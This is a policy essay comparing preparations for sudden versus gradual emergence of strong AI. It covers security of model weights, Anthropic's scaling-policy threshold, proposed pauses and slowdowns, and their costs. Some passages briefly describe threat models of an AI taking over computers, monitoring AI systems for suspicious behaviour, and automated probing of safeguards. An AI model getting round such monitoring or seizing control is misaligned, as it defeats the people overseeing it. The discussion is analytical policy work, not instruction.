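This reasoning doesn't always favour waiting, because waiting may also be irreversible. A government that has trained nobody to test advanced AI can't acquire experienced staff in a month. The easier an early step is to undo, the more options it keeps open. Hiring testers leaves most later choices available, but a law that drives a whole line of research abroad might not.

### Huge losses and wasted measures

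A very large loss can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. If the staged plan's loss under sudden emergence were 10,000 instead of 60, the government should prepare fully even if the probability of sudden emergence were only about one in a thousand. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend every increase in safety spending by pointing to an unlikely but possible catastrophe.

The size of the disaster matters less than how much of it the plan would prevent. If full preparation only reduced the loss from 10,000 to 9,980, its advantage would still be 20, and the probability at which it becomes the better choice would stay at 34 per cent. Anyone who cites a huge loss to justify a measure therefore needs to explain how that measure would prevent it.

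Precautions can also cause disasters. If full preparation had a one in a thousand chance of causing an extra loss of 10,000, perhaps by giving a few people control of the most powerful systems, its expected loss would rise by 10. The staged plan would then be better even at 50 per cent. When tiny probabilities on both sides decide the result, the calculation is probably too fragile to rely on. But Erdil's and Kokotajlo's odds are much larger, so the case for preparing doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

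Early measures also have more ordinary drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that large companies can afford but start-ups can't, obstacles to open-source development, and limits that make AI less useful for defence. They add that nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. These drawbacks are spread out and slow to appear, so planners may well underestimate them. If full preparation cost 45 instead of 25 under slow development, it would become the best plan at a 51 per cent chance of sudden emergence instead of 34, and someone who put the chance at 50 per cent would choose to prepare in stages.

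All these results come from invented numbers, so the 34 per cent figure is no guide to what a real government should do. The arithmetic is useful mainly for finding which disagreements affect the choice. In the example, the choice depends heavily on whether tripwires work, but raising the probability of sudden emergence from 40 to 60 per cent doesn't change it if the remaining probability is split equally. A government that replaced the invented losses with its own estimates could find that different disagreements matter. It should be suspicious of any plan that wins by only a point or two.

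### Whether to work on the earliest scenario first

Unlike a government, a researcher or a charity adds only a little to what everyone else does, and so has to ask where its work would help most. In 2014 the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that safety research should generally concentrate on fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, many more people would become worried and might do hundreds of times as much safety work as everyone before them. In a fast takeoff, there would be little safety work beyond what people had already finished, so each extra piece would count for more.

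Suppose the early scenario gets 1,000 person-years of work in total and the later one gets 100,000. If the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total work done, it is 100 times as valuable in the early scenario. Even if the early scenario has a 10 per cent chance of happening and the later one 90 per cent, the expected value of an extra year is about 11 times as high in the early scenario (100 × 10/90).

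That result is strong, but it assumes that an extra year is useful even when time is short. A ten-year project can't help if strong AI arrives in one year. Money can also be hard to use quickly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, because new organisations and new researchers take time to develop. It estimates that one community working on these problems has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold over eight years.

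Success might also be worth less in the early scenario. Preventing AI from taking control is more valuable if people then avoid dictatorship, war and other ways of wasting the future. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought note, each estimated how well people would do this if full automation of AI research came in 2027, 2035 or 2045. By Taylor's estimates, the future would be about 1.3 times as valuable if the date were 2035 rather than 2027, and by MacAskill's, about 1.5 times. Both rated 2045 lower than 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

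On those figures, if the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely, someone who could lower the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could lower it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well be able to do this, but that donors should focus on dates closer to 2035. More tentatively, it suggests that people trying to improve what happens after AI takeover has been avoided should focus on 2045.

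Taylor and MacAskill call several of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say that on another day they might have rated the 2027 future highest. Their estimates of the future's value also differ about fivefold for 2027, though their ratios are close. The general point, that neglect alone doesn't make a scenario the best one to work on, is more secure than any of the numbers.

Early scenarios may not stay neglected either. Many people turned their attention to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic. If everyone who accepts the argument for early scenarios acts on it, slower work will lose people it needs. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about dates matters even more for the whole portfolio of work than for one person's choice. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that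 he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He wants governments to hedge against an early arrival while building institutions and treaties that may take many years. He also warns people not to treat broad uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date suits them.

The argument for early scenarios fails most clearly when a decision can change which scenario happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought technical researchers could reasonably work as if takeoff would be fast, but that people choosing an overall strategy should not, because their choices might make it slower. In the invented example, if full preparation also reduced the chance of sudden emergence from 50 per cent to 30, its expected loss would fall from 30 to 26. A planner who assumed sudden emergence would happen would not count this benefit.

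## Which preparations suit which scenario

A few preparations change the odds of sudden emergence, but most only help people cope with whatever happens. Their value therefore depends largely on how long they take to work. Officials who improve a law after each accident need several accidents and several years, whereas a lock on a server room only has to be installed before someone attempts a theft.

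| Measure | If strong AI emerges suddenly | If it develops slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights and research secrets | Vital, since a theft can end the leader's chance to slow down | Useful, though rivals may soon build something similar |
| Reports on unreleased models | May be the only warning outsiders get | Useful, though released models already show a lot |
| A rehearsed way to slow or stop | Works only if people have already practised it | Useful, and people can build it up gradually |
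| Rules revised after incidents | Too slow | Works well |
| Support for workers | Helps only if payments can start at once | Works well |
| Societal resilience | Gives partial protection | Works well |
| Merging development into one project | Leaves fewer places to guard and to stop | Removes competition and outside comparison |
| Releasing open weights | Puts dangerous abilities beyond recall | Lets many people study and adapt models |

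### What has to exist before a sudden jump

Anyone who copies a model's file of weights has the model. Companies can limit which people and programs read the file, and cap how much data leaves the machines that hold it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, so under a cap of one gigabyte a day a thief would need 2,000 days to copy it. That cap is practical for a model in internal use, but a model with millions of customers sends out far more than a gigabyte of text every day.

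Research secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are small. If Greenblatt is right that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, an employee could send it in one email. Christiano argued in the interview with Patel that companies should pause further work on algorithms until they can secure both their weights and their research secrets. Otherwise China could steal the system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their models going badly wrong.

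Outsiders also need to know about a system before its developer releases it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers some unreleased models, and METR's staff now work inside the company as what Amodei calls embedded evaluators, with access much like an employee's. Brinsa argues that once a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. Companies object that disclosing details would help their rivals, but a regulator can read a report without publishing it. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give officials the unredacted evidence.

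An untested plan for pausing AI research is worth little. Somebody must have the authority to order the pause, know which computers it covers, and keep AI services running for the hospitals and banks that use them. Engineers who no longer write most of their own code may also struggle to work without the model they have just switched off. A two-week drill can reveal these problems before a real emergency, which might end before the company could fix them.

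### Measures that improve with practice

Slow development gives people time to respond to accidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary. Amodei signed it and described it as only a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility.

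A weak first agreement is a reasonable start if there are ten years to strengthen it, but if strong AI emerges suddenly, there will be no time to improve it.

Lawsuits have the same limitation, because they start after the harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that AI companies should stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states mostly free to go further. With enough time, states can try different rules and copy the ones that work.

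The right support for workers also depends on how fast AI develops. Anthropic proposed wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wage insurance typically pays part of the difference when someone moves to a worse-paid job. If it covers half, someone whose pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000 a year receives $10,000. That suits slow development, when workers can usually find another job. If AI replaced most workers within a year or two, many of them would have no new wage to top up. Capital accounts, which give people a stake in investments, could still pay out, but only if they had been growing for a while before then.

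Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* uses "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to deal with harm, whichever system causes it. Hospitals that can run for a week without their computers are more resilient, and so are water companies that repair software flaws quickly. Governments can help by collecting reports of incidents, protecting whistleblowers and hiring people who understand the technology. These steps are useful even if AI progress stalls.

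Resilience would also help somewhat in a sudden emergence. Byrnes imagines the leading AI taking over poorly defended computers and using them to reach others, so better-defended computers would slow that first step. But people design defences against attacks they can imagine, and a system far more capable than people might find attacks they hadn't imagined.

Testing safeguards helps in both scenarios, especially if machines do the testing. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it offers rewards to. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' findings on its biological weapons filters. A company can run such a system on each new model as soon as the model exists, however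 fast new models arrive.

### Putting development in one project

Some measures would be good in one scenario and harmful in the other. The most drastic is to merge the leading developers into a single project, probably under government control. If each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance per year of having its best model stolen, the chance that at least one of them is robbed in a given year is 41 per cent. A single project might attract twice as much effort from spies and have a 20 per cent chance, which is still only about half as high. The project would also have no domestic rivals to race, and one decision would be enough to stop it.

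If development is slow, those gains come with serious drawbacks. Outsiders now judge AI progress largely by comparing several companies' models, which they could no longer do. A flaw in the project's training method would affect every copy of the only leading model. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands create single points of failure. A merger also deliberately puts one developer far ahead, which is half of what makes sudden emergence dangerous.

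Open-weight release suits slow development better than sudden emergence. It spreads knowledge and prevents monopoly, which is valuable over many years, but a released model can't be recalled if it turns out to be dangerous. A government unsure of the scenario could get much of the benefit of a merger from common security standards and a shared procedure for stopping, and could still drop either later.

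### What crosses Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as a voluntary framework, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The policy's current version took effect on 8 July 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace at which the company's models improve doubles.

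The doubling test covers a danger that METR had found missing from Anthropic's February risk report, namely a large speed-up before AI has fully automated research. It has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as would normally take two. It compares the pace with what it would have expected without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
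- AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet the test, since the pace also depends on things other than labour. The choice of baseline matters a lot too, because the test requires doubling the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much. Suppose a company's models usually gained 15 points a year on some index in that period, but once sustained a rate of 18. The company would have to gain 36 points a year to meet the test, so doubling its usual pace to 30 would fall short.

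METR's estimate of a doubling uses an average of the earlier pace, so it doesn't settle whether the company has met its own test. The stricter baseline, the fastest earlier pace, has an advantage because a slow period like the one before late 2025 lowers only the average.

### From the August report to the November filing

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Latest models covered by Anthropic's August risk report |
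| August | Anthropic reports that AI is speeding up its progress, but less than twofold |
| 26 October | In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review and its wider assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
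| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

In August, Anthropic was less confident than before that it remained below the threshold, SiliconANGLE reported. METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. On 6 November, Cotra interpreted METR's new findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

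The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, because the threshold concerns the company's pace and what it expects next, and the doubling does not have to come from a single released model. Anthropic said that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Benchmark scores show the results of research months after researchers do the work, so a company that waited for the scores would always act late.

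A tripwire based on expectations can therefore go off earlier, but a forecast made from private data is harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark trend, which anyone can in principle recalculate. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and its forecasts were among the material it kept METR from publishing.

If the July models had crossed the line, Anthropic took almost four months to say so. This wasn't clearly a failure, because the evidence in July was ambiguous. But a tripwire isn't much use unless it works on ambiguous evidence, and this one belonged to a company that was measuring itself unusually carefully.

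### Who decides, and what happens next

Anthropic decides whether it has met its own threshold. METR can publish a different opinion but can't trigger anything. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's board, may ask for an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. No government has a role in the policy. Zinner found no separate announcement that Anthropic had met the threshold, so in those first days the public could learn of it only from a document written for investors.

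Under the policy, Anthropic's aim at the threshold is to record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, an approach it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models have the goals it intended, and risk reports that outsiders review. The policy contains stronger recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

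So the planned response to a doubling of the pace is mostly to watch more closely. That is useful if growth is fast but visible, because better records would show people what to correct. Better records would not be enough in a sudden emergence, because people would have no agreed way to stop it.

### Four ways to slow down

Several groups asked for stronger measures in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that the world lacks such tools today and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. People could support building these tools without agreeing on when to use them.

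The AI Futures Project wants to use that option now. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They believe companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would be disastrous. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, they would restart development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

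Christiano's pause on new algorithms has a narrower purpose and would last until companies had secured their models and secrets. He doesn't think any single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will help find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Good security would at least let a company slow down then.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a pause, calling stopping both infeasible and undesirable, but he thinks AI companies need to slow down enough to get through the coming period safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement, and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Some earlier coverage overstated the change of mind. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging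 an industry-wide pause, but the sentence quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) said only that an effective slowdown would probably be good if it were possible.

His speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Its researchers would keep using the older model, so progress would continue at the older model's speed. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

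*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time each step would gain.

| Step | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI better than top experts at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
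| One six-week delay to pre-training | 2 to 3 days before dangerous abilities arrive | |

The six-week delay gains so little because research continues, and the later training run can use whatever researchers find in those weeks. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect of this delay. The figures for the longest waiting period are probably too high for Amodei's proposal, because they assume that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, not only to significantly better models. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from the same group whose model had just failed to predict METR's findings.

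### What a delay costs

Delaying strong AI would postpone any new medicines it could bring. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of a little over 8 billion. Suppose strong AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is more than even its keenest supporters promise. A two-month delay would then result in 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The delay would still save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. A ten-year pause would have to lower that chance by more than seven percentage points.

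The objection is therefore weak against a waiting period and much stronger against a pause of many years. One commenter on the six-week delay says that Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 15 to 25 per cent. At those odds, and counting only deaths among people alive today, a ten-year pause would have to remove roughly 30 to 50 per cent of that risk to be worth it. Lifland believes many years are needed because he thinks the problem can't be solved in one or two.

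The AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace thinks her colleagues worry far too much about regulating the wrong amount. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with that from too little, and that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down, which she would welcome. That holds only if the rules slow the dangerous work. A rule that burdened careful companies and missed a careless one would do harm without delaying that work.

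### Whether anyone could enforce it

A large training run is fairly easy to detect because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Research on algorithms is much harder to detect because a few people can develop an idea on a small cluster. Christiano's pause would therefore be difficult to verify from outside, though it may be the most useful pause if stolen secrets are the main danger.

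A waiting period needs a clear line between ordinary software and self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some experts at a 2025 workshop saw AI's growing role in research as a sign of full automation to come, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing tools. Amodei accepts that there is a broad range, from AI that filters training data to AI that builds its successor unaided. A company could avoid the wait by calling a new model a minor update, unless an on-site evaluator could see how much better it was.

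Lifland prefers a cap on the compute a company spends on AI research, because it doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is. If a company may use only a tenth as many chips for research, it has to cut both its automated researchers and the experiments they run. Officials would still have to check how the company used its other chips, since a data centre that serves customers by day could run experiments at night.

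Voluntary steps raise the same difficulty. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pre-training and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone at the company would report a fake pause, given how public the claim was. Amodei says the company needed the time to improve its security and its training for good behaviour. People outside the company cannot yet tell how much of the delay went beyond its normal schedule.

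### Rivals abroad

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If rivals didn't slow down at all, a two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up most of a six-month lead. A single domestic waiting period would therefore leave some of the lead intact, but a domestic pause of several years would not. This is why Lifland thinks safety requires a deal with China. For the same reason, one signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* thinks slowing down works only if countries do it together, and warns that doing it badly could make things worse.

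Those figures may exaggerate the loss. Companies that distill American models can't copy models that haven't been built yet, so they would slow down too once they caught up. Amodei also thinks the United States can hold China back in other ways, and he supports three bills in Congress that would tighten controls on chips. But controls can't protect a lead if someone steals the model, so Christiano's and Amodei's arguments for slowing down both depend on good security.

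Another argument against one company stopping alone is that a less careful rival could take the lead. A company that sees an 80 per cent chance of things going well if it leads, and 60 per cent if the rival does, would expect stopping to make the outcome worse. But nearly every company can reason this way, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's own race to the front makes others race as well. The argument also doesn't apply to a pause that binds everyone.

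So far the two governments have agreed on very little. They are setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would be useful in either scenario, but it doesn't slow AI development.

### Pausing at the wrong time

A pause could come too early. If the true speed-up at Anthropic is 1.3 rather than 2, there may be several more years to prepare, and a long halt now would use up political support that people need later. Chips could also pile up during a pause. If they kept growing at the recent rate of about 3.3 times a year, the world would have eleven times as many after two years. The first company to resume could use them all at once, which might cause the sudden emergence the pause was meant to prevent. But companies would probably order fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, and a cap on research compute could stay in force after the pause and rise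 slowly.

Some people fear that a pause would never end. Grace considers this very unlikely, since people won't forget about a technology that valuable. She may be a little too confident, given what happened to nuclear power in Italy. Italians voted against it after the Chernobyl accident, and the country has had no working reactor since 1990. But other countries kept their reactors, and some countries would probably go ahead with AI too unless nearly every government wanted the pause to continue.

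Waiting too long is harder to correct than pausing too early. A company can restart a training run within weeks of an unnecessary pause, but it can't get back a stolen model, and a government that doesn't seek agreement on a pause until an intelligence explosion is under way may not finish negotiating before the explosion is over. Securing the models, placing evaluators in more companies and rehearsing a stop are early steps that require little sacrifice. None of them depends on knowing yet whether 2027 is the right year to stop.
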